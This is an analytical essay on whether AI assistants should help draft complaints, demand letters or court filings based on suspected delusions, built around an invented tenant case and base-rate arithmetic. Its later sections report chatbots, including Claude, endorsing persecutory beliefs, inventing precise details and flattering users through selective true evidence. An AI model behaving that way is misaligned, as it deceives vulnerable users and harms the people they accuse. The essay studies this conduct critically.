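# Should an AI assistant help draft formal claims that rest on beliefs it suspects are delusional?

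## What is being asked, and what counts as a delusion

People use AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude to draft formal claims. In a formal claim, such as a complaint to a regulator, a letter demanding money, or a court filing, a person asks an institution or another party to act on alleged facts. People who once had to hire a lawyer or struggle alone can now get a fluent claim in a minute, and the number of AI-written claims is growing.

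Some people who ask for help with a formal claim hold beliefs that are probably delusional. If the assistant writes what they want, an official or an accused person will have to deal with the result. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes users who acted on conspiracy theories that an AI had endorsed. If the assistant refuses, a real wrong may go without a remedy, since some landlords and employers do mistreat people who have delusions. The question is whether an assistant should help draft such a claim and, if so, which parts and in what words.

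### The tenant's request

In an invented case, a tenant asks an assistant to draft a complaint to a housing ombudsman (an independent official who looks into disputes between residents and landlords) and a demand letter to the landlord. The heating has been off for five weeks, and the tenant has dated photographs. The tenant also writes that the landlord, working with the police, pumps gas through the vents to read the tenant's thoughts. The tenant wants both documents to include this claim.

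The heating complaint is sound, but a caseworker who sees the thought-reading claim in the opening paragraph may never look properly at the photographs. *The role of Mental Health Care Act status in dignity-related complaints*, a study of complaints by psychiatric inpatients, warns that valid complaints may go unheard because the complainant may be psychotic.

The thought-reading is probably delusional, since gas cannot be used to read thoughts. Bokhari, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age*, trace similar beliefs back to a case John Haslam published in 1810, of a patient who believed that an "air loom" controlled him with magnetically charged gases. Later patients had delusions about radio, television and then the internet. In the largest recent group the review covers, 104 of the 201 patients with delusional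 thinking described delusions about technology.

The gas itself could still be there. Carbon monoxide has no colour or smell, and mild poisoning causes headaches, dizziness and flu-like symptoms (Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, 2009, *Accidental carbon monoxide poisoning in our homes*). A tenant without heating for five weeks may well have bought a portable heater or lit something indoors. *Carbon Monoxide Poisoning* (Velasquez, Patchana and colleagues, 2017) describes a man who came to an emergency department with headache, fatigue and an altered mental state after working for three days in a garage with a diesel space heater.

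Carbon monoxide can also cause new neuropsychiatric symptoms after a patient seems to have recovered, typically 2 to 60 days later, according to *Atypical progression of delayed encephalopathy post-carbon monoxide poisoning with fluctuating psychotic symptoms*. In the case it describes, these included psychotic symptoms. So the sentence about gas may be part of the delusion, or the danger may be real and only the explanation wrong. Exposure to the gas may even have led to the belief.

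These are single cases, so they don't show how often a strange complaint about gas conceals a leak, but they do show how easily people miss one. *Accidental carbon monoxide poisoning presenting without a history of exposure* (Bennetto, Powter and Scolding, 2008) describes a man whose friends found him confused in the mobile home where he lived alone. His doctors tried brain imaging, a lumbar puncture and biopsies, but diagnosed the poisoning only several weeks later, when he had recovered enough to tell them what he last remembered. An assistant with only one paragraph of text can't rule out a leak.

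### How the diagnostic manuals define a delusion

Most psychiatric diagnosis relies on two manuals, the American Psychiatric Association's DSM-5-TR and the World Health Organization's ICD-11. The DSM-5-TR defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence," as quoted in *I was trying to save the world*, a study of Western Buddhist meditators. The fuller ICD-11 definition, which appears in the *Delusion* entry of Rouen University Hospital's CISMeF catalogue, describes a belief that is demonstrably untrue or not shared by others, usually based on a wrong inference about the outside world. The person holds it firmly, and contrary experience or evidence changes it only briefly, if at all. Beliefs that the person's culture or subculture ordinarily accepts, such as articles of religious faith, do not count.

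Together, the manuals support a working definition of a delusion as a fixed belief that a person holds with strong conviction despite clear contrary evidence, and that their culture or religion does not explain.

A belief can be true and still count as a delusion. The DSM-5-TR sentence does not mention falsity, and ICD-11 lists it as an alternative rather than a requirement. *Construct representation and definitions in psychopathology*, a paper on how psychiatrists define the term, gives the example of someone who firmly believes that the authorities are watching, finds proof of it in every trivial event, and by coincidence really is under surveillance. The belief is true, but the person's way of holding it is still delusional. Similarly, a hostile landlord or a real leak would not make the tenant's belief about thought-reading any less delusional, and that belief does not show that the landlord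 is innocent.

Clinicians also distinguish bizarre delusions from nonbizarre ones. ICD-11, in CISMeF's *Bizarre delusion*, calls a delusion bizarre only if it concerns something the person's culture would regard as physically impossible. *Delusional Disorder*, Keshavan's page in the Merck Manual, lists being followed, poisoned or infected among the nonbizarre themes, because these things do happen. The tenant's belief has elements of both, since a landlord poisoning a tenant through the vents is unlikely but possible, while a gas that reads thoughts is impossible. Both elements fit the ICD-11 description in CISMeF's *Persecutory delusion*, where the central theme is that someone is attacking, cheating or conspiring against the person or somebody close to them.

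A delusion is a symptom, and a person can have one with few other symptoms. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from psychosis, which may also involve hallucinations and disorganised speech. Keshavan describes delusional disorder as firmly held false beliefs that last at least a month without other psychotic symptoms, and says most patients can keep a job if the work is unrelated to the delusion. A clear and well-organised letter is therefore poor evidence that its writer has no delusion. Keshavan adds that people with the persecutory type may appeal repeatedly to courts and government agencies, so for some of them, making formal claims is part of the disorder.

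Diagnosis requires a clinician to assess the person, take a thorough history and exclude other causes, such as drugs, dementia or epilepsy. An assistant can do none of this, so it can only suspect a delusion. A suspected delusion here means a belief that the assistant judges likely to be delusional from text alone, without a diagnosis or outside evidence.

### Near relatives

Many people who make wild-sounding claims are not delusional. Ordinary error is the most common explanation for a false statement in a complaint, and it differs from delusion in that the person gives up the belief when shown good evidence against it. Suppose the tenant thinks the landlord has switched off the boiler out of spite, and then an engineer's report shows a failed pump. If the tenant drops the accusation, it was a mistake. Keshavan also distinguishes delusions by whether the belief persists despite clear and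 reasonable evidence to the contrary, but concedes that the distinction is hard to make when the belief is plausible, as with a spouse's infidelity. Some worries that sound paranoid are also correct. A smart thermostat, for example, may well record when somebody is at home. Bokhari and colleagues want clinicians to know enough about technology to tell a proportionate privacy concern from a conspiracy belief and from a fixed delusional conviction.

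Conspiracy beliefs usually concern a threat to society, while persecutory delusions concern a threat to the believer. For example, "the police spy on everyone through smart meters" is a conspiracy belief, but "the police are spying on me through my vents" suggests a persecutory delusion. *Why conspiracy theorists are not always paranoid* (Alsuhibani, Shevlin and colleagues, 2022) used questionnaires from three British samples of 496, 1,519 and 638 people to test whether the two kinds of suspicion reflect one underlying trait or two. Two correlated traits fit the answers better in all three samples. Paranoia was associated with low self-esteem, while conspiracy belief was associated with high self-esteem in the two larger samples. The participants were students and members of the public, so the result concerns tendencies in the general population and provides little direct evidence about diagnosed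 delusions.

*Conspiracy Beliefs and Monothematic Delusions*, a philosophical paper, argues that neither kind of belief generally comes from a fault in how the person forms beliefs, and that psychiatrists have no good ground for calling only delusions pathological. One practical test for a delusion used to be that nobody else held the belief. Kristinsdottir, Freestone and colleagues (2025), in *Pathological fixation on shared beliefs*, point out that the internet has blurred this test, because sizeable online groups now form around very eccentric ideas. A tenant who believes his landlord is gassing him might find a forum of people who believe the same about their landlords, and it is unclear whether that forum is a "subculture" in the ICD-11 sense.

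Of the concepts close to delusion, the overvalued idea is the hardest to distinguish from it and has the longest connection to the courts. *MB26.6 Overvalued ideas*, an entry on the medical coding site Find-A-Code, sets out the two meanings ICD-11 allows. An overvalued idea may be an unreasonable, lasting belief that the person can still admit might be wrong, or a conventional or plausible thought that has taken over the person's life. A tenant who spends every evening for three years on the five cold weeks, long after the landlord has repaired the boiler and paid compensation, would fit the second meaning even if everything they believe about the heating is true.

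McKenna (2017), in *When Is a Delusion Not a Delusion?*, retells the classic case, which the German psychiatrist Emil Kraepelin described in 1905, of a master tailor who was in debt. The tailor locked a creditor and a bailiff in his house while he went to lodge a complaint in court, and the court convicted him of false imprisonment. When a newspaper made fun of the affair, he sued it three times and lost each time. He then appealed to higher and higher courts, then to two ministries, the Grand Duke and the Emperor. By the end he believed that Freemasons and Jewish financiers had obstructed the whole legal system. His petitions imitated legal documents, with "Concerning" at the top and "grounds" at the bottom, and they were full of half-understood legal terms, stray exclamation marks and coloured underlining. Any clerk could learn something about the writer from these features, which an AI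 assistant would remove.

Psychiatrists have never agreed on what people like the tailor have. Kraepelin at first classed the condition as a form of paranoia but later removed it, partly because the belief seemed to start from outside events. His contemporary Eugen Bleuler proposed drawing a line somewhere in the middle of the scale and counting only those beyond it as paranoid. A century later, the systematic review *Vexatious litigant vs paranoia querulans* found the literature still split. Of 26 studies on how to conceive of the condition, nine treated it as a psychosis, five as a neurosis and five as a behavioural disorder, while seven found no psychiatric diagnosis. "Querulous behaviour" is the safer term because it describes conduct and leaves the diagnosis open. It means persistent, escalating pursuit of a grievance, out of proportion to the original loss and damaging to the person's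 own life.

Weak legal arguments differ from delusional claims because they are wrong about the law, and every alleged fact may be true. A tenant who demands ten years' rent for five weeks without heating has a bad claim but is not delusional. Followers of the Sovereign Citizen movement, who argue that ordinary statutes do not bind them, are usually not delusional either. Courts reject their argument, but they learned it from one another, and Kristinsdottir and colleagues treat the movement as a subculture influenced by conspiracy thinking.

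Finally, a person with a delusion differs from a liar in believing the claim, and will often sign a statement of truth without hesitation. If the tenant had faked the dates on the photographs, the tenant would know the complaint was false. The two kinds of complaint can look identical on paper, and a sincere accusation may harm the landlord as much as a dishonest one.

### Three documents, four interests

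The tenant wants two documents, and a court filing may follow if those fail. They differ in what happens once the tenant sends them.

A complaint starts an inquiry by the receiving body, meaning the court, regulator, ombudsman or agency that must read and answer a formal claim. The body checks whether the matter falls within its powers. If it does, a caseworker typically asks the landlord for an account and for records such as repair logs, and the ombudsman then reaches a finding. The caseworker can put the allegation about the boiler to the landlord and leave out the one about thought-reading, though someone still has to read the whole complaint.

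A demand letter puts pressure on a named person. It describes a wrong, asks for a remedy by a certain date, and usually threatens legal action if that date passes. It goes straight to the landlord, and no official reads it first. If it contains the accusation about the police and the gas, the landlord alone decides whether to repair the boiler, call a lawyer, or look for a way to end the tenancy.

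When someone files a claim, the court opens a case, and a defendant who has received the papers must answer within a fixed time, usually 21 days in the US federal courts, or risk losing by default. The person who files also takes on duties and can be penalized for what the filing contains. Many tenants would file as self-represented litigants, people who bring or defend a case without a lawyer ("pro se" in the United States). If the tenant names the police as a defendant, the police need a lawyer to answer, however hopeless the allegation.

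The request affects four interests. The tenant has an interest in choosing what to say and to whom, including things other people find absurd. The tenant's health is a separate interest, because help with a claim may strengthen the belief behind it. *Michael Kohlhaas Syndrome* (Ward, 2021) describes a Swiss case in which hospital staff thought a paid legal helper had done this to a patient. The receiving body has an interest in spending its limited time on claims it can act on. The landlord and any police officer the tenant names have an interest in not having to answer for crimes nobody committed.

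## How an assistant can suspect a delusion, and how often it will be wrong

The tenant, the landlord and the ombudsman could all lose something if the assistant misjudges the belief about thought-reading. The assistant can judge the belief from the conversation, any files the tenant uploads and whatever it can recall from earlier chats.

### Signs in the text

An implausible mechanism, such as the tenant's thought-reading gas, is the easiest sign to spot. Mere strangeness is weaker evidence, because readers disagree about what is strange. In *Diagnosing delusions*, Bell, Halligan and Ellis (2006) reviewed studies of how far clinicians agree when they judge the same cases. Most of the studies reported kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. The mean was 0.69 for delusions in general but only 0.39 for "bizarre" delusions. The second figure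 excludes studies with serious flaws, such as one whose raters had discussed cases together every week for a year and a half. One possible explanation, from a psychiatrist interviewed in The Carlat Report, a psychiatry newsletter, is that what seems plausible depends on the reader's worldview.

Unfalsifiable reasoning is closer to the definition of a delusion. Suppose an engineer tests the air and finds nothing, and the tenant replies that the landlord must have turned off the supply that morning. If the police also find nothing, the tenant takes this as proof that they are involved, so no result could count against the belief. But this sign appears only after someone has offered contrary evidence, which a first message rarely contains.

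A growing list of conspirators, like that of Kraepelin's tailor, is another sign. Sheridan, James and Roth (2020), in *The Phenomenology of Group Stalking (‘Gang-Stalking’)*, analysed 50 accounts posted online of "gang-stalking", organised harassment by a group. Of these, 80% described a conspiracy of several agencies and 64% an official cover-up, while 32% implicated the police and 26% the neighbours. Some details resemble the tenant's. One writer described being gassed at night, and 40% of the accounts mentioned mind control or something like it.

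These percentages describe people who already called themselves gang-stalked, so they don't show how often a complaint about hostile police and a cover-up is delusional. One of the remarks that Sheridan and her co-authors classed as police involvement was only that the police turn a blind eye, and many victims of real crimes could have written that.

People with persecutory beliefs may also read mundane events as proof. *Linguistic Analysis of Online Communication About a Novel Persecutory Belief System (Gangstalking)* (Lustig, Brookes and Hunt, 2021) examined 420 threads from a large gang-stalking forum. Members described their harassment as a build-up of many small acts, each harmless alone, such as a stranger clearing their throat or giving them a dirty look. They also worried about collecting enough evidence to convince other people. A housing complaint based on such beliefs might include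 a long log of every click from the vents and every cough from next door. But a landlord who wants a tenant gone may well harass them in small ways, and a sensible adviser would tell the tenant to keep a log.

Sleeplessness and distress are better evidence about a person's state than about their claim. THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) reports that OpenAI planned to detect users who express feelings of invincibility after sleep deprivation. That combination suggests mania, in which delusions can occur. Poor sleep and fear alone are very weak evidence of delusion, since anyone might sleep badly after five weeks without heating.

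Earlier chats can make a delusion seem more or less likely. They may show that the tenant has suspected three previous landlords of the same thing, or that the tenant readily drops a suspicion when shown evidence against it. In May 2026 OpenAI described "safety summaries", which carry safety-relevant context from earlier conversations into new ones. In more than 4,000 evaluations the summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some of them contain mistakes. An assistant that relies on a mistaken summary could suspect a delusion before the tenant mentions gas.

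### What the assistant cannot check

The assistant can't question the landlord or neighbours as a caseworker could, or examine the tenant and talk to relatives as a psychiatrist could. It can ask for documents, but it sees only what the tenant chooses to send.

Medical records would be of limited help in identifying delusions. Dolan (2026), in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, reports that 61% of the "AI psychosis" cases at one large medical centre involved patients in their first episode of psychosis. Many such patients would have no earlier diagnosis on record. The figure comes from people who reached a hospital, and users who never see a doctor may differ.

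The assistant also can't see how the tenant reacts to doubt or hear how the tenant talks about other subjects. If the tenant pastes in a draft that another AI system wrote, even the writing style isn't the tenant's own.

### How well people and models judge from text

Psychiatrists can sometimes agree almost perfectly on whether an account is delusional from its text alone. In *‘Mind Control’ Experiences on the Internet*, Bell, Maiden and colleagues (2006) gave three psychiatrists 40 personal accounts from the web, ten each about mind control, cancer, depression and being stalked. The psychiatrists saw only plain printed text and did not know the study's purpose. Their mean kappa for the presence of delusions was 0.92, and all three judged every mind-control account delusional.

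That was an easy test, though. The mind-control writers blamed such things as a police brain implant and a "telepathic amplifier", and few readers would confuse their accounts with one about chemotherapy. Nobody interviewed the writers, so the result shows that the raters agreed, but not directly that they were right. Seven of the ten mind-control writers mentioned contact with psychiatric services, which gives the ratings some support.

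Agreement is much lower on everyday speech. *Automated Detection and Classification of Delusion-related Content in Naturalistic Audio Diaries* (Chen, Tauscher and colleagues, 2026) used transcripts of audio diaries from people with at least moderate persecutory thinking. Two licensed clinical psychologists labelled the transcripts and agreed on whether a delusion was present 61.8% of the time, before a third expert settled their disagreements.

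Chen and colleagues then tested three language models on 122 of the transcripts. On whether a delusion was present, a majority vote of the three models scored 0.87 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of real cases that the models catch). The models did worse at naming the type of delusion. With a simple prompt, 52% to 60% of the types they assigned were correct. Detailed rules about what *not* to label raised this to between 67% and 75%.

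One transcript shows why the task is hard. The speaker felt that people were searching online for things to use against them, but added that it took a while to realise how irrational such thoughts were. The human experts labelled this a persecutory delusion. One model gave the same label, but another found no delusion because the speaker expressed doubt. When the researchers had the two models debate, the first quickly switched to the second's answer. That answer is defensible if a delusion must be a *fixed* belief. A more capable model would not remove this kind of disagreement, because the disagreement is about the labels that researchers use to score the models.

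In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) studied the chats of 19 people who had shown delusional thinking while using chatbots. Their model flagged 80% of the user messages that human raters judged delusional, but a third of the messages it flagged were not delusional according to most raters. The raters agreed moderately with one another (kappa = 0.53).

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 19 users' delusional spirals, which are runs of exchanges where user and chatbot reinforce a false belief expressed in each other's messages. They wrote that their labelling tool was meant to describe these logs, not to detect delusional conversations in general.

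All this work concerns web pages, diaries and long chats. A person asking an assistant to draft a complaint may be more guarded than a diarist, and may mention the thought-reading only in passing or leave it out.

### How common the problem is

How often a suspicion is right also depends on how common delusions are among the people who ask. The best-known estimate comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), which found possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania in about 0.07% of users active in a given week and 0.01% of messages. Platformer calculated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users is about 560,000 people. OpenAI's estimate still seems to be the latest public figure more than a year later.

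OpenAI called it an initial analysis and warned that the number could change materially as its methods improved. Such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the result substantially. The company also counted possible signs it detected in text, without confirming them by diagnosis. Because the figure covers emergencies, it may leave out a calm person with a long-standing delusion who writes orderly letters to the ombudsman. It may also include someone with mania but no delusion.

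We can't infer the share of delusional drafting requests from this figure. The share could well be higher than 0.07%, since some people with persecutory delusions appeal to courts and agencies repeatedly. It will also vary by channel. Stalking Risk Profile's *Great article on 'gang stalking' in the New York Times* says that possibly a quarter of the queries these stalking specialists receive through their contact form come from clearly unwell people who believe an organised group is stalking them. A general-purpose assistant that also drafts complaints about late parcels should get a far smaller share.

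### Why most suspicions could be wrong

Suppose an assistant receives 10,000 requests to draft formal claims, and 100 of them (1%) rest on delusions. If it flags 80% of those 100 and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,900, it will flag 80 claims that rest on delusions and 198 that are sound or merely mistaken. Only about 29% of its 278 flags will be correct.

In general, if *b* is the share of requests that rest on delusions (the base rate), *s* the share of those the assistant catches and *f* the share of other requests it wrongly flags, then the share of flags that are right is

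*sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

In the next table, *s* stays at 80% and *f* at 2%, and only the base rate changes. The first row uses OpenAI's 0.07% and the last row uses the stalking specialists' one in four, both only as illustrations.

| Base rate | Rightly flagged, per 10,000 | Wrongly flagged, per 10,000 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07% | about 6 | about 200 | 3% |
| 1% | 80 | 198 | 29% |
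| 10% | 800 | 180 | 82% |
| 25% | 2,000 | 150 | 93% |

The assistant's suspicions are nearly always wrong in the first row and nearly always right in the last, even though it is equally good at spotting delusions in both. OpenAI makes the same point in a footnote, noting that if one person in 10,000 has a disease, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

The 80% and 2% figures are invented, and real tools may do worse. *AI Psychosis* (2026) describes a classifier for delusion-related Reddit posts with a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.88, on data in which about half the posts were delusion-related. Its published scores are consistent with wrongly flagging between 2% and 6% of unrelated posts. If only 1% of posts were delusion-related, between about 13% and 31% of its flags would be right, instead of 94%.

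Mehta and colleagues' model labelled 15.3% of user messages as delusional. If its measured accuracy held across all the logs, it wrongly flagged about 6% of the messages that were not delusional. If an assistant had the same error rates on drafting requests, and 1% of those requests rested on delusions, about 12% of its flags would be correct.

The 29% is an average over all flags, strong and weak, so the assistant may still have good reason to take the tenant's sentence about thought-reading seriously. An assistant that flagged only physically impossible claims might catch 40 of the 100 delusional requests and wrongly flag only about 10 of the others, in which case 80% of its flags would be right. But it would miss the other 60 people, including anyone who falsely believes the landlord is poisoning them, since that is physically possible.

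Several signs together can also turn a weak suspicion into a strong one. In the 1% example, a flag is 40 times as likely for a delusional request as for any other (80% against 2%), so it raises the odds of delusion from 1:99 to 40:99. A second sign that is five times as common in delusional requests would raise them to 200:99, a probability of about 67%. This calculation is valid only if the signs are independent. The tenant's claims about gas, thought-reading and police accomplices are all part of one story, so an assistant that counts them as three independent signs will be too confident.

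A first impression is therefore a reason to look more closely. If the assistant in the 1% example refused every request it flagged, it would wrongly turn away 198 people to stop 80. Asking a question such as "has anyone tested the air?" does almost no harm to a wrongly suspected tenant, so the assistant needs far less certainty to ask it than to refuse.

### True claims that sound mad, and false ones that sound sane

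In 1972 Martha Mitchell, whose husband had been running President Nixon's re-election campaign, told reporters that the campaign was involved in illegal acts. She also said that a security man had held her in a California hotel room and that she had been sedated against her will. Nixon's circle spread the story that she was a drinker and unstable. The Watergate scandal confirmed much of what she had said, and one of the convicted burglars later supported her account of the hotel. The psychologist Brendan Maher named the "Martha Mitchell effect" after her. It occurs when a clinician mistakes a true but improbable report for a delusion. Her case is a single example and doesn't show how often clinicians make this mistake.

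Some secret government experiments on people's minds did take place, although claims about them also sound like textbook delusions. Bell, Maiden and colleagues found that people who wrote about being under mind control often cited MKULTRA, a classified CIA project that tested mostly drug-based techniques on people who had not consented. A person who complained at the time of being secretly drugged by the government might have been right. MKULTRA is not evidence that a writer today has a brain implant, and an assistant should give a true precedent little weight for or against a claim.

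Of the claims that sound mad, group stalking has been studied the most. Sheridan and James (2015), in *Complaints of group-stalking (‘gang-stalking’)*, analysed an anonymous online questionnaire completed by 1,040 people who described themselves as stalking victims and met research definitions of stalking. Of these, 128 (12.3%) reported stalking by a group. The researchers compared them with a random sample of 128 people who reported a single stalker. They judged all the group-stalking reports likely to be delusional, but only five (3.9%) of the single-stalker reports.

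This is strong evidence that a report of group stalking should raise suspicion, but weaker evidence that every such report is false. The respondents had chosen to take part, and the researchers judged them from a questionnaire, without examining them or investigating the alleged stalkers. If an assessor treats the idea of organised stalking as a reason to suspect a delusion, a true report is unlikely to be recognised as true.

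Some reports that sound delusional are true. In 2019, eBay employees ran a harassment campaign against a Massachusetts couple who published a newsletter about online selling. They sent the couple live cockroaches and a bloody pig mask, and travelled to their town to watch them. Several of the employees later pleaded guilty in federal court. An assistant that read the couple's complaint before the arrests would have had good statistical grounds for doubting it, even though it was true.

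An assistant can also make the opposite error and miss a delusion, as it might have with the five people in the comparison group, whose reports of a lone stalker sounded ordinary. If the 3.9% rate held for all 912 respondents who did not report a group, about 36 of them would probably have been delusional, compared with 128 in the group-stalking set. An assistant that watched only for organised groups would then miss more than a fifth of the likely delusional reports.

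### Who is believed

Being wrongly doubted is a harm in itself. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it "testimonial injustice" when a listener gives someone's word too little credit because of prejudice. Crichton, Carel and Kidd argue in *Epistemic injustice in psychiatry* (2017) that people with psychiatric diagnoses are especially vulnerable to this because they are stereotyped as irrational and unreliable. A listener who knows about the diagnosis may take even an accurate complaint as another symptom. Even without a diagnosis, an assistant could similarly discount the photographs because of the thought-reading claim, acting on a suspicion that is wrong more often than right.

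Doubt can have good grounds. On Fricker's account, the injustice lies in prejudice, and a listener who doubts that a gas reads thoughts because no gas can do so is not showing prejudice. Ignoring strong signs of delusion can also wrong the person. Sheridan and James found that respondents who reported group stalking had more depressive and post-traumatic symptoms than those who reported a single stalker, and more trouble at work and in their social lives. In the 50 online accounts, 42% of the writers described psychological damage and 16% expressed hatred or violent tendencies. An assistant that treats such a person's fears as an ordinary grievance, out of respect for their testimony, may leave them alone with something frightening and treatable.

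Under both arguments, the assistant can judge the tenant's statements one at a time. It can believe the dated photographs, doubt the thought-reading and treat the gas as a possible leak. A plausible statement is harder to judge when it rests on the tenant's word alone. The tenant might add, for example, that the landlord comes in at night and moves things around. A third of the gang-stalking accounts described secret entry to the home, but landlords have keys, and some do let themselves in.

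## What drafting a claim does to the belief behind it

Suppose the tenant's belief about thought-reading is a delusion, as the assistant suspects. The tenant first writes, "I think something is coming through the vents, and I wonder if the police know about it." An hour later the tenant has a demand letter. Paragraph 4 alleges that the landlord released gas into the flat "on at least eleven occasions". Paragraph 5 alleges that police officers "acted in concert" with the landlord, and paragraph 6 alleges that this amounts to assault, harassment and conspiracy.

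The letter might strengthen the belief in several ways. It replaces "I think" and "I wonder" with numbered allegations, and its legal categories make the story sound like one that courts recognise. It also fills a gap in the story with a figure, eleven, that the tenant never gave. Once the tenant sends the letter, they can back down only by withdrawing an accusation. If the ombudsman rejects the complaint, the tenant may decide that the ombudsman is part of the plot.

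All of this is plausible, but the evidence is uneven. Researchers have documented chatbots endorsing persecutory beliefs and supplying details that nobody could know. The effects of legal wording and of filing on the belief have mostly been inferred.

### Allegations and legal categories

Complaints have conventions that suit a persecutory story. In *Traumatic journeys; understanding the rhetoric of patients’ complaints*, a study of complaints about hospital care, every writer tried to some degree to show that the complaint was legitimate. Many first presented themselves as good patients who followed the rules, then reported a series of transgressions. This is a sensible approach that an adviser might well recommend, but a tenant with a persecutory delusion who follows it will describe a blameless person whom others wrong again and again, which is what the tenant already believes. We can't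 tell from a collection of complaints whether writing this down deepens the belief.

The closest experimental evidence concerns ordinary opinions. Sharma and colleagues cite *Co-writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch and colleagues, 2023), in which people wrote with a model that favoured one side of a question. Both the opinions in their texts and their own views shifted. This suggests that people can absorb a position from a text they helped to write, though shifting an opinion is very different from strengthening a delusion.

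There is even less evidence about legal categories. Sharma and colleagues describe a group of conversations that includes legal disputes, workplace conflicts and criticism of institutions. The assistant called users' opponents "abusive" or "monsters", assigned blame in percentages and praised confrontational tactics as a "kill shot". Users then cited these judgments to justify increasingly aggressive actions against neighbours, institutions and business opponents. But the labels were moral rather than legal, and nobody measured whether they made users surer of the facts. The word "assault" in a numbered paragraph probably carries at least as much authority as "abusive" in a chat, but this is a guess.

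### Endorsement and invented detail

Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical tasks, which left about 110,000. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each of these for "reality distortion potential", the potential to leave the user with false beliefs about the world. The top rating, "severe", applied when Claude confirmed a delusional belief or supplied fabricated information. To protect privacy, software grouped similar conversations and summarized each group, so the researchers worked from the summaries rather than the conversations.

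Severe potential for distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations (about 1,140 of the sample). Signs of "actualized" distortion, meaning that the user had adopted the false belief or acted on it, appeared in 0.048% (about 720).

Both figures are rough. When the researchers compared Opus 4.5 with a human labeller on 50 conversations, the two gave the same rating 74% of the time and were within one level of each other 96% of the time. The actualized figure is probably too low, because a user who acts on a false belief may never return to report it. Neither figure measures how often requests to draft a claim go wrong. Nor is either a rate for persecutory delusions, because the severe category also includes people Claude told that they were prophets or had found a cure for cancer.

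One group of severe conversations closely resembles the tenant's case. Over 30 to 50 exchanges or more, Claude told users that others were targeting them, using words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". It treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof of a plot by relatives, colleagues or intelligence services. Users asked "am I crazy?" and took each reassurance as further evidence. Claude seldom questioned the story or suggested professional help, and was inconsistent when it did.

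Claude most often distorted reality through sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. The second most common distortion was "false precision", giving specific answers to questions that nobody can answer, such as the percentage chance that another person is in love with the user. Outright fabrication was rare. These findings support the worry about the eleven occasions fairly directly. A formal claim may make false precision more likely because it needs dates, names and a sequence of events, whereas a chat about the vents can stay vague.

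The study mentions legal work only briefly. In one summary, Claude wrote complete scripts for legal documentation, breakup messages and job applications, which users accepted with replies like "perfect" and "I'll send this". Legal and regulatory matters were among the less common subjects of such scripts, and none of the further groups in the appendix tables is about court filings. Some users who acted on distorted beliefs filed documents, while others moved home, ended relationships or confronted the supposed conspirators. Sharma and colleagues don't say what the documents were or who received them. Most of the users who acted on distorted beliefs still held them when the conversation ended.

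They also seemed to like the conversations. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, those with moderate or severe reality distortion potential got more approval than average. So did those in which the user had visibly adopted a false belief. Conversations in which users acted on Claude's scripts and showed signs of regret got much less approval than average. A developer who relied on such ratings would therefore see disapproval of the love letter that embarrassed its sender, but approval of the complaint about thought-reading gas. The ratings apply to whole conversations and come only from users who chose to give them, so they don't prove that users liked the endorsement itself.

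### Why true statements are not enough

Forbidding the assistant to invent anything would help but would not be enough. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) shows why with a mathematical model.

In the model, a user considers a yes-or-no question, such as whether the landlord is guilty, and starts out 50% sure that the answer is yes. In each round the user voices an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to their current belief, so a user who is 70% sure of guilt says "guilty" 70% of the time. The chatbot then receives two new pieces of evidence, each with a 3/5 chance of pointing towards the truth, and reports one. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while a sycophantic one picks whichever best supports the opinion the user just voiced. In the first version of the model, the sycophantic chatbot may also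 make up evidence. The user assumes the chatbot is impartial and revises their belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

Suppose the landlord is innocent and the chatbot is a sycophant that can report only true evidence. An impartial chatbot would report something incriminating 40% of the time. When the user has just said "guilty", the sycophant can find something incriminating unless both pieces of evidence point to innocence, which happens with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. It therefore reports incriminating evidence 64% of the time. The user would expect an impartial chatbot to do so 60% of the time if the landlord were guilty, so the reports look like evidence of guilt even though every one is true.

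Each incriminating report multiplies the odds of guilt by (3/5) ÷ (2/5) = 1.5, and each exonerating one divides them by 1.5. A user who starts at even odds passes 99% certainty once incriminating reports outnumber exonerating ones by 12.

These settings also imply a tipping point. When the user says "innocent", the sycophant reports incriminating evidence only if it has nothing else, with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. For a user whose confidence in guilt is *q*, the chance of an incriminating report is therefore

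0.64*q* + 0.16(1 − *q*),

which exceeds one half once *q* is above about 0.71. Below that level the user tends to drift back towards the truth, and above it the user tends to drift further away. Someone who arrives already convinced starts on the wrong side.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false answer. With a chatbot that always flattered and could invent evidence, this happened in half of the conversations. Restricting the chatbot to true statements lowered the rate, but it stayed above that of an impartial chatbot even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic. Warning users that the chatbot might flatter them also lowered the rate. Among warned users, though, the sycophantic chatbot restricted to true statements misled more of them than the one that could invent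 evidence, probably because selective use of facts is harder to detect than made-up evidence.

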